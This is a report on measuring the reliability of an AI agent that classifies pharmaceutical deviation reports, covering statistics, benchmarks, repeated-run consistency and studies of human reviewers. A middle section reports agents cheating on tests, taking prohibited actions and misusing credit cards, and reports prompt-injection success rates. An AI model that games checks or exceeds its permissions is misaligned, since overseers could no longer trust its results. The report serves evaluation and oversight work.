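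Testing the new version soon rules out such extreme failures. But Littlewood and colleagues show that counting the old version's record as the new one's gives optimistic results, even when the new version is certainly no worse. The old version may have been worse than its record suggested, and the new one may have improved just enough to pass a short test. Passing that test would then make a mediocre new version look excellent.

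The unit can rerun the 300 archived cases on every new version. This takes little work because the reference answers already exist. But if staff rewrite the agent's instructions after each mistake and rerun the same cases, the agent will eventually pass because its instructions were written to fit those cases. Each new version therefore also needs to be tested on some fresh cases.

The unit can also run both versions on a year's reports and have experts read only those where they disagree. If the versions differ on 12 of the 2,000 reports, the experts can judge in a day whether the change made the results better or worse. This method doesn't detect errors the two versions share, and small differences in success rates are hard to prove. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) compared ways for an agent to recover from a failure. Where the best option led by 5 to 10 percentage points,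 certifying it as the best would have taken hundreds or thousands of runs of each option.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Aviation engineers reached the limits of this method decades ago, when software took over functions whose failure could bring down an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a tester running one copy would wait over 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

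Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer has no prior opinion about a system, and it has run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing. An observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of another billion. By the same reasoning, an agent that has classified 40 critical deviations correctly has roughly an even chance of classifying all of the next 40 correctly.

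Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues, because frequent faults show up first and rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from one military-style command and control program, testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

These limits apply to extreme requirements. The main computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report that testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. The requirement could be that modest because the station had other protection if the system failed, just as good reviewers can catch the deviation agent's errors.

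Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested fast. The deviation agent is such a system, since it receives a report about every four hours and can process one in minutes. But it lacks a supply of critical reports with reliable answers to test it on. When an organisation handles millions of cases, even a very high average success rate leaves many errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) cites an OpenAI model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, that avoided violations on 99.9441% of internal safety tests, which is still more than 500 failures per million requests.

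### Using what was known before the test

A confidence bound leaves out what the quality unit knew beforehand, such as how an earlier version performed. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge in a prior, the probabilities an assessor assigns to every possible error rate before seeing the results. The assessor then updates these probabilities as results come in. But hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate, so people tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve.

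Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), the assessor might state only, "I am 90% confident that the error rate is at most 0.1%." The calculation then uses the prior that leads to the worst conclusion among all those that fit this statement.

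If the quality unit held that belief about missed critical deviations, the worst-case expected miss rate before testing would be about 10%, since the agent might miss everything if the belief were wrong. After 40 correct classifications, it would fall to about 0.2%. Someone who initially considered every miss rate equally likely would expect 2.4% after the same 40. The difference between 0.2% and 2.4% comes almost entirely from the prior belief. With 50% confidence in that belief instead of 90%, the worst case after 40 correct classifications would be about 0.8%.

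The method therefore depends on how good the reasons for the 90% are. An assessor of aircraft software can point to design records and mathematical analysis of the code. A drug manufacturer that rents a language model has little of this, and a vendor's general test scores are weak evidence that the model will handle deviation reports reliably. Even thorough assessments can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. A small doubt can also raise the expected failure rate far above the claimed one. In a talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of a system with a 90% chance that its failure rate is one in ten million missions and a 10% chance that it is one in a hundred. The average is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it due to the 10% chance.

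Others object that the method is too pessimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) examines how many correct results would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 4,602. A conservative analysis that keeps only three facts about that prior can require 46,861. If the assessor has stated too little in advance, no number of successes after a single failure is enough.

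Salako and Muhammad defend this result on the ground that it shows how little the evidence rules out. That is a fair defence, but a company still has to decide whether to use the agent, and a method that can never approve an agent after one mistake won't help it much. The company can avoid this problem by stating more detailed beliefs, provided it can justify them.

Strong prior evidence reduces the amount of testing needed but does not eliminate it. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that 69 million would be enough if the company already had 90% confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than the average driver. They propose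 starting with a small fleet and letting each period of safe operation justify a limited expansion. A manufacturer could do the same by starting the agent in one area of one plant.

### Sampling finished work

Quality departments already use similar arithmetic, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a delivery. An inspector examines a random sample and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. An organisation can apply the same procedure to a batch of the agent's classifications.

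A random sample of 50 outputs often contains no errors even when 1% of the agent's outputs are wrong. The chance that it includes at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. An inspector who accepts any batch with an error-free sample would therefore accept about 60% of batches with a 1% error rate and about 8% of batches with a 5% error rate. To have a 95% chance of finding an error when 1% of outputs are wrong, the inspector needs to check about 300 outputs, the same number as in the rule of three.

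Acceptance sampling treats every item alike, so it suits vials better than deviation reports. More than a third of random samples of 50 reports would contain no critical deviation, and so would provide no evidence about the most important errors, those made on critical deviations.

Risk-based sampling concentrates checks where serious errors are likely. Suppose the agent labels 1,600 reports as minor in a year, and four of them are actually critical. A random sample of 50 has a 12% chance of including at least one of the four. Taking all 50 from the sterile filling area, which produced 200 of the reports, raises that chance to 69% if all four came from there, but reduces it to zero if none did.

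The quality unit should therefore keep some random checks in every area, and it must correct for the uneven sampling when estimating an error rate. Suppose reviewers read 40 of the minor reports from the sterile area and 10 of the other 1,400, and find two errors, both in the sterile area. The raw error rate is 4%, but the weighted estimate is only about 0.6%, because the sterile area accounts for an eighth of the reports. The ten clean reports from the rest of the plant provide very little support for that estimate, since they rule out only error rates above 26% there.

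## Tests on set tasks: success rates, repeated runs and altered conditions

An agent's measured error rate depends on who set the tasks and how they marked the answers. Most published results come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of marking. A quality unit will often see a benchmark score before it runs its own tests, because developers quote these scores when they release a model.

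### How an agent benchmark works

A benchmark consists of tasks, an environment in which the agent works on them, a grader that marks each attempt, and a score that summarises the marks. For example, τ-bench (tau-bench) tests agents on customer service. In the airline version, which Rabanser and colleagues describe and used to study agent reliability, each task gives a simulated customer an identity and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The environment is an imitation booking system with schedules, fares and passenger records, plus a written policy on which changes and refunds the agent may make. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and changes them. A program then compares the resulting database with the one that correct handling would have produced. The attempt passes only if the two match, and the score is the share of attempts that pass.

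Comparing databases makes marking quick and repeatable, but it does not cover how the agent reached the result. An agent that changes the right booking without checking the customer's identity still passes, although a bank or an airline would treat the missing check as a failure.

Other benchmarks are graded differently. GAIA consists of general questions that require web searches, attached files and several steps of reasoning, and its grader accepts only answers that match a short reference answer. When an agent produces a report or a design, a person or another AI model has to judge it. The grading rules must also cover agents that stop before finishing. Anthropic explains in its notes to the results for its model Claude Opus 5.5 that AutomationBench counted interventions by the model's safeguards as failures, which lowered the score. That rule would sometimes be wrong for deviation reports,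 because an agent is right to stop and ask for a missing pressure log.

An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. On its hard version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% with one scaffold and 42% with another, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Princeton University's *Claude Code* reports that the same model scored 78% with a third scaffold. Princeton's researchers also corrected a few grading errors and then declared the benchmark solved, according to the university's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. A manufacturer that uses a different scaffold from its vendor's can't assume it will get the same score. It also has to test again if it changes its agent's tools or instructions, even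 when the model stays the same.

### Results on professional work

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents can do paid freelance work from start to finish. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, in 23 fields including architecture, data analysis and video animation. The agent must deliver the finished product, and evaluators decide whether it meets the standard a client would expect of a professional. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects that pass.

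The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in tests that also used stronger scaffolding. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so a quality unit should check a score's date and model version before counting it for or against an agent.

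Even the best agent failed on most projects, and the automation rate doesn't distinguish a near miss from a useless result. Failures are also easier to see in freelance projects than in compliance work. A client can see that an animation is broken, but a misclassified deviation report looks just like a correctly classified one.

Some tests come closer to office work in a regulated organisation. Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, gave 18 models routine tasks in seven areas of business software and kept all the test cases offline. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* draws on 75,172 graded trials. The best agent, GPT-5.5, succeeded in all five attempts on 52% of the tasks, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

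AI Model Report gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 64.4% on a finance agent test by the company Vals AI, with no breakdown by type of task. A bank could not tell from this figure whether the agent failed at arithmetic, finding documents or applying rules, so it would not know which work to keep away from the agent. The testers have also removed easier tasks as models improved, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

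Harvey LAB tests agents on legal work, and Artificial Analysis publishes its tasks along with the models' finished documents. In one task, the agent receives an internal memo and the contracts from a company sale, and has to write a report on every clause that deals with a change of control or the transfer of a contract. This resembles a compliance review, and both are hard to mark because the grader has to notice any clause that was left out.

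A drug manufacturer will still have to build its own test, because success with contracts or office software is weak evidence that an agent can tell a major deviation from a critical one.

### Wrong answer keys, leaked answers and cheating

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists several kinds of error. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, so an agent could fail by following the rules. Some tasks referred to dates already past, which made the requested action impossible.

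These errors changed the results considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 clean ones, according to Princeton University's *Provider: Google*. Rabanser and colleagues found that models also appeared much better at judging their own work on the clean tasks. If an agent solves a task and reports high confidence, but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key, it wrongly appears overconfident.

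A plant's archive can contain wrong answers, and an agent that repeats them will score higher than one that gets those reports right. Experts should therefore review each disagreement between the agent and the archive without knowing which answer is the agent's.

Test answers can also leak. According to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline Leaderboard*, the university withdrew one agent's τ-bench results because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for Rabanser and colleagues' study, describes three leaks in the GAIA tests. The agent had permission to open a file containing the answers, folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and in many cases it went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers removed the answers from the file, renamed the folders and blocked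 the known websites.

An agent that classifies deviation reports usually has access to the company's records, which contain the answers to any test built from archived reports. The test therefore needs a copy of the records as they stood on the day of each report, and somebody should read a sample of the agent's logs to see which files it opened.

Reading agents' logs has exposed many cases of cheating. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found agents searching for a benchmark online instead of solving the task, and agents misusing credit cards while booking flights. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. NIST had people confirm each case it reports, but accepts that its search may have missed others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used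 an AI model to search agents' logs for prohibited actions, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this search may also have missed cases. Every leading model tested in its cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, took prohibited actions after raising concerns about them.

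The rates differ enormously between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of 25 scenarios that record how often agents exploit a loophole instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these figures:

| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
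| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures come from scenarios where cheating is possible, so they don't measure the share of ordinary tasks on which an agent would cheat. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that agents get such chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work, and that the rate to aim for is "very close to 0%".

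Cheating inflates test scores, and the same habit can cause errors in live work. Gray Swan attributes much of this cheating to training, because a model that developers reward for passing checks may find ways to pass without doing the work. A deviation agent with this habit might come to favour the rating "minor", which passes the software's checks without the notice that a "critical" rating requires.

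### Running the same task more than once

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so a single attempt at each task leaves open whether a success was typical. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. Agent A always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Agent B has a 90% chance on every task. A test that runs each task once can't tell them apart, but a test with eight runs per task can:

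| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved in all eight runs | 90% | 43% |
| Tasks solved at least once in eight runs | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

The second row shows pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of *k* runs. For agent B it is 0.9^8, or 43%. The third row shows pass@k, the share that it solves in at least one of *k* runs. Pass@k is useful when a person can pick the best of several attempts, as a programmer can by running the code. It overstates the reliability of an agent whose first answer takes effect.

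Outcome consistency comes from Rabanser and colleagues. For each task, they take the observed success rate *p* and calculate

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and then average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent B's score is (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64.

An earlier version of the study used a formula that gave zero to every task on which the runs did not all have the same result, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that alternated between success and failure. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it in the version published at the ICML conference in 2026. Four successes out of five now score 0.36. The new formula measures consistency in the runs that took place and tends to overstate the agent's consistency when there are few of them. With five runs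 per task, agent B would score about 0.71 on average.

Agents with the same pass^k score can have very different average success rates. In Toloka's test, GPT-5.5 succeeded five times out of five on 52% of tasks. That result is consistent with an average success rate anywhere from 52%, if the agent failed every attempt at the other tasks, to 88%, if it had the same chance of success on every task.

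Newer models may fail in a way more like agent A. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. The model passed 58 of the 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. Three of its five failures were therefore on the one task it never solved, and it solved 18 or 19 tasks every time.

The deviation agent reads each live report once, so either agent would misclassify about 200 of the 2,000 reports in a year. The agents differ in what the quality unit can do about these errors. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a fixed set of failures because developers can find and repair it, or put guardrails around it. If agent A always fails on reports about one kind of sensor, the unit can send those to a person, provided staff can recognise them in advance. But if agent A never recognises contamination,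 it will miss every case, even if it is run again.

Agent B's errors are easier to catch by repetition. If its errors are independent from run to run, three runs will disagree on about 27% of reports, which a person could then read. All three runs would be wrong on only 0.1% of reports, or two a year. Real agents rarely have errors that random, so the quality unit should measure how often all the runs are wrong together before it relies on repetition to catch errors.

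Inconsistency is a problem in itself for a regulated organisation. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two, with the same request and policy each time. A manufacturer would also have trouble explaining to an inspector why it investigated one pressure drop and only logged an identical one.

### What happens when conditions change

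Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 clean airline tasks and 165 GAIA questions. They ran each task five times under normal conditions. Where a model allowed it, they set its temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. They then changed one condition at a time:

- They had another model, GPT-4o, reword each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce.
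- They made tool calls fail, with a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error on each call.
- They changed the format of the data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o read the logs for broken rules.

From these runs they calculate twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. Safety covers how often and how seriously the agent breaks rules. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99%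 of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% could still score well on average.

Two of the predictability measures, calibration and discrimination, are easy to confuse. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check.

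The Princeton dashboard gives scores for each model. Those for three of them come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA*, the Google page and Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
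|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy came with only small gains in reliability. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 16.7% for the weakest model to 80.0% for the strongest, while reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

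Accuracy and reliability scores need to be compared with care because the two scales work differently. Claude 3 Haiku fails four airline tasks in five but still gets a reliability score of 0.70, because failing every time counts as consistent and robustness compares the model only with its own normal performance. Giving such a weak agent 0.70 leaves little room for improvement, so part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the researchers built the score. A quality unit should never use a reliability score without also checking accuracy.

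The separate measures are more useful than the total. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more than technical faults did, though the effect varied widely between models. On GAIA, rewording cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by nearly a third. This is a concern for deviation reports, because an operator and a quality manager may describe the same event differently. Rewording did less harm on τ-bench, probably because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from. This is a good reason to give an agent a narrow task and few tools.

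Most models scored near 1 for coping with faults, but this part of the test was mild. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. As a result, only about 2% of calls end in a fault that reaches the agent. A good score is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if the laboratory database were down all night.

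Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench and in some cases got worse on GAIA. Many organisations would like to let an agent handle the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to people. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose discrimination scores are 0.52 and 0.57, this would be hardly better than choosing the cases at random. With GPT-5.5 it would help somewhat, though high-confidence errors would still get through. The quality unit can test this by sorting the agent's answers on old reports by confidence and counting the critical deviations missed in the most confident ones.

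The study also found that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but vary the order. This makes the records harder to compare for an auditor who has to reconstruct what an agent did. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways.

Newer models broke fewer rules, but the combined safety score can make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 for safety on τ-bench, yet it broke at least one rule in about 6% of tasks. The score is based on the frequency of breaches multiplied by their average severity, so a fairly low frequency gives a score close to 1. The most common breach across all models was a wrong charge or refund, which a bank would want to know about separately.

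Problems often occur together, as when a hurried report arrives while a database is slow. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) varies the number of repeated runs, the wording and the rate of faults together, and grades each answer by its effect on the system rather than its text. It tested agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old models, so its method is more useful to a quality unit than its scores.

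Tests that vary the wording of a task or introduce faults do not cover deliberate attacks, which Rabanser and colleagues leave out. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, such as an email from a supplier. In Gray Swan's tests of this, attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's model was the most resistant in these tests but also had the 62.8% cheating rate, so a good result on one kind of misbehaviour does not show how a model will do on another.

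### Whether better models make reliability measures unnecessary

Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. Some people argue that separate measures of reliability are redundant and that developers only need to make models more capable, because an agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent and could correctly report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks.

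The objection is partly right about consistency. An agent with an average success rate of 60% can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.04 to 1, but at 99% the lowest possible value is 0.96. Repeated runs therefore reveal smaller differences in consistency between agents as accuracy rises. This matters because models have improved since the study. In late November 2026 the Princeton dashboard still had no results for models newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April or May. GPT-5.5 automated 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a small fraction of the share Claude Fable 5.2 automated in November.

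High accuracy is much weaker evidence of how an agent will do on the other measures. An agent that gets 99% of well-written reports right could do far worse on badly written ones. An agent with an overall error rate of 1% could still miss half of the year's critical deviations.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, and another scaffold could have produced quite different results. An AI model judged the safety breaches and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures and how to combine them was partly subjective. They set the temperature to zero, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the most accurate setting. Their changes to data and tools left out common events such as a new database version or a redesigned form.

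The small number of tasks is another limit. With 26 airline tasks, each counts for almost four percentage points, so the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.1%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (80.8%) amounts to a third of a task.

### What a quality unit can decide from such tests

A quality unit can build a small benchmark from its own archive and apply the Princeton methods to it. It might take 300 critical reports, restore the records as they stood on the first day, and run the agent five times on each. Suppose the agent always classifies 297 correctly and has an 80% chance of classifying each of the other three correctly on any run. A single run through all 300 would give a perfect result about half the time. Five runs would most likely reveal at least two of the three inconsistently classified reports, and staff could look for what they have in common.

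The unit could then rename a database field, make the pressure log unavailable and have an operator rewrite the reports in night-shift shorthand. In each condition it should count the critical reports that the agent labels minor or major, and read the logs of some successful runs to check that the agent used the evidence and did not find the answer elsewhere.

Poor results are enough to reject an agent. If it misses critical deviations in tidy, complete reports, there is little reason to expect better from live ones. The unit can also use the results to choose between two agents when the difference is large, and to identify which reports a person should still handle. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use, but warn against treating a good score as sufficient. Developers can tune an agent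 to score well without fixing the underlying failures, so the unit should withhold some of its test reports from the vendor.

A good result justifies the next step in a trial, such as letting the agent draft classifications while a person still does the work independently. Removing that person would need further evidence, because the test covers only the conditions its designers thought to include and involves no reviewer.

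## Experiments on people who check AI output

If nobody redoes the agent's work, a reviewer who has already seen its answer has to catch its errors. That reviewer may catch far fewer of them than the same person working alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

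A radiologist who gives the right grade despite a wrong suggestion has caught an error, so these figures amount to detection rates of about 20% and 45%. The product was simulated and made many mistakes, so the rates don't transfer directly to a working agent, but they show that experience reduces missed errors without eliminating them. Most trials of this kind involve clinicians, so a quality unit has to judge how closely its own reviewers resemble them.

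### Giving up a correct judgement

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) defines two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias: omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person abandons a correct judgement because the machine's output contradicts it. A reviewer makes an omission error if she overlooks contamination because the agent wrote "minor". She makes a commission error if she correctly judged the contamination "critical" but changed her mind after seeing the agent's rating.

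Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured commission errors among 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, a net benefit for a clinic that wants better answers overall. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. A quality unit should care most about that figure, because it employs the reviewer to catch the agent's errors.

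In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they then changed their estimate from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance of giving in to bad advice was higher than 7%.

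It is unclear how much the label "AI" affects people's judgement. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and found no difference in their accuracy.

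Some professionals trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois's business school, describes two experiments on how auditors use AI-supported advice from specialists. In the first, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills before working on a case, and others wrote about their weakest. The researchers told the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that experienced auditors who lacked the digital skills now in demand reacted defensively to such advice. A reviewer who reacts this way might catch more of an agent's errors, but would also overturn correct classifications.

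### Rare errors, persuasive explanations and lack of time

In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, whereas the deviation agent errs in 5% of reports and might label a critical deviation "minor" only four times a year. People are worse at finding things they seldom see. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people looking for an object in cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A trial with many errors may therefore overstate how well reviewers will catch errors in live work.

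Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide limited attention, so it need not be a sign of laziness. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment also checked less when told errors were rare.

Explanations can make a wrong answer harder to reject. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The fluent prose of language models may be even more persuasive, though *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found did not test this directly.

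An explanation's usefulness probably depends on whether it makes the answer easier to check. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the deviation agent writes "pressure was below 10.0 millibar for six minutes" and links to the log, the reviewer can verify that in seconds. But if it writes that the risk to the product was low because the disturbance was brief, she has to assess the risk herself to know whether to believe it.

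In the pathology experiment, experts abandoned correct judgements about as often with a time limit as without one, but the limit made their estimates less accurate. Time pressure may also lead reviewers to look at less of the evidence. Lijo gave an AI reviewer drafts that each contained one wrong figure and varied how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may differ, but they also cannot check a draft against records they have no time to open.

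### Whether reviewers lose the skill to judge

People who stop doing a task themselves may get worse at it, and then at checking an AI's work on it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

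The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study cannot show that AI caused the drop. The AI days were chosen at random, but the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,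 a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that this time could have affected the result considerably. She also thinks the patients in the two periods probably still differed after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

In the study's second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that past trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because their unaided doctors had already lost skill. But a change in the patients would also lower both rates. The drop was also largest at the centres that started highest, which the researchers acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

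Later studies did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, a difference that disappeared after statistical adjustment. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, 2026), a non-randomised study of 53 doctors over three years, also found no decline in unaided detection.

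The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't exclude a loss. The unadjusted confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Skill loss in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven, and spotting polyps on a screen is quite different from judging a deviation. The manufacturer can test its own staff cheaply by having them classify a few dozen reports before the agent arrives, and a comparable set without the agent every six months afterwards.

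### Which remedies work

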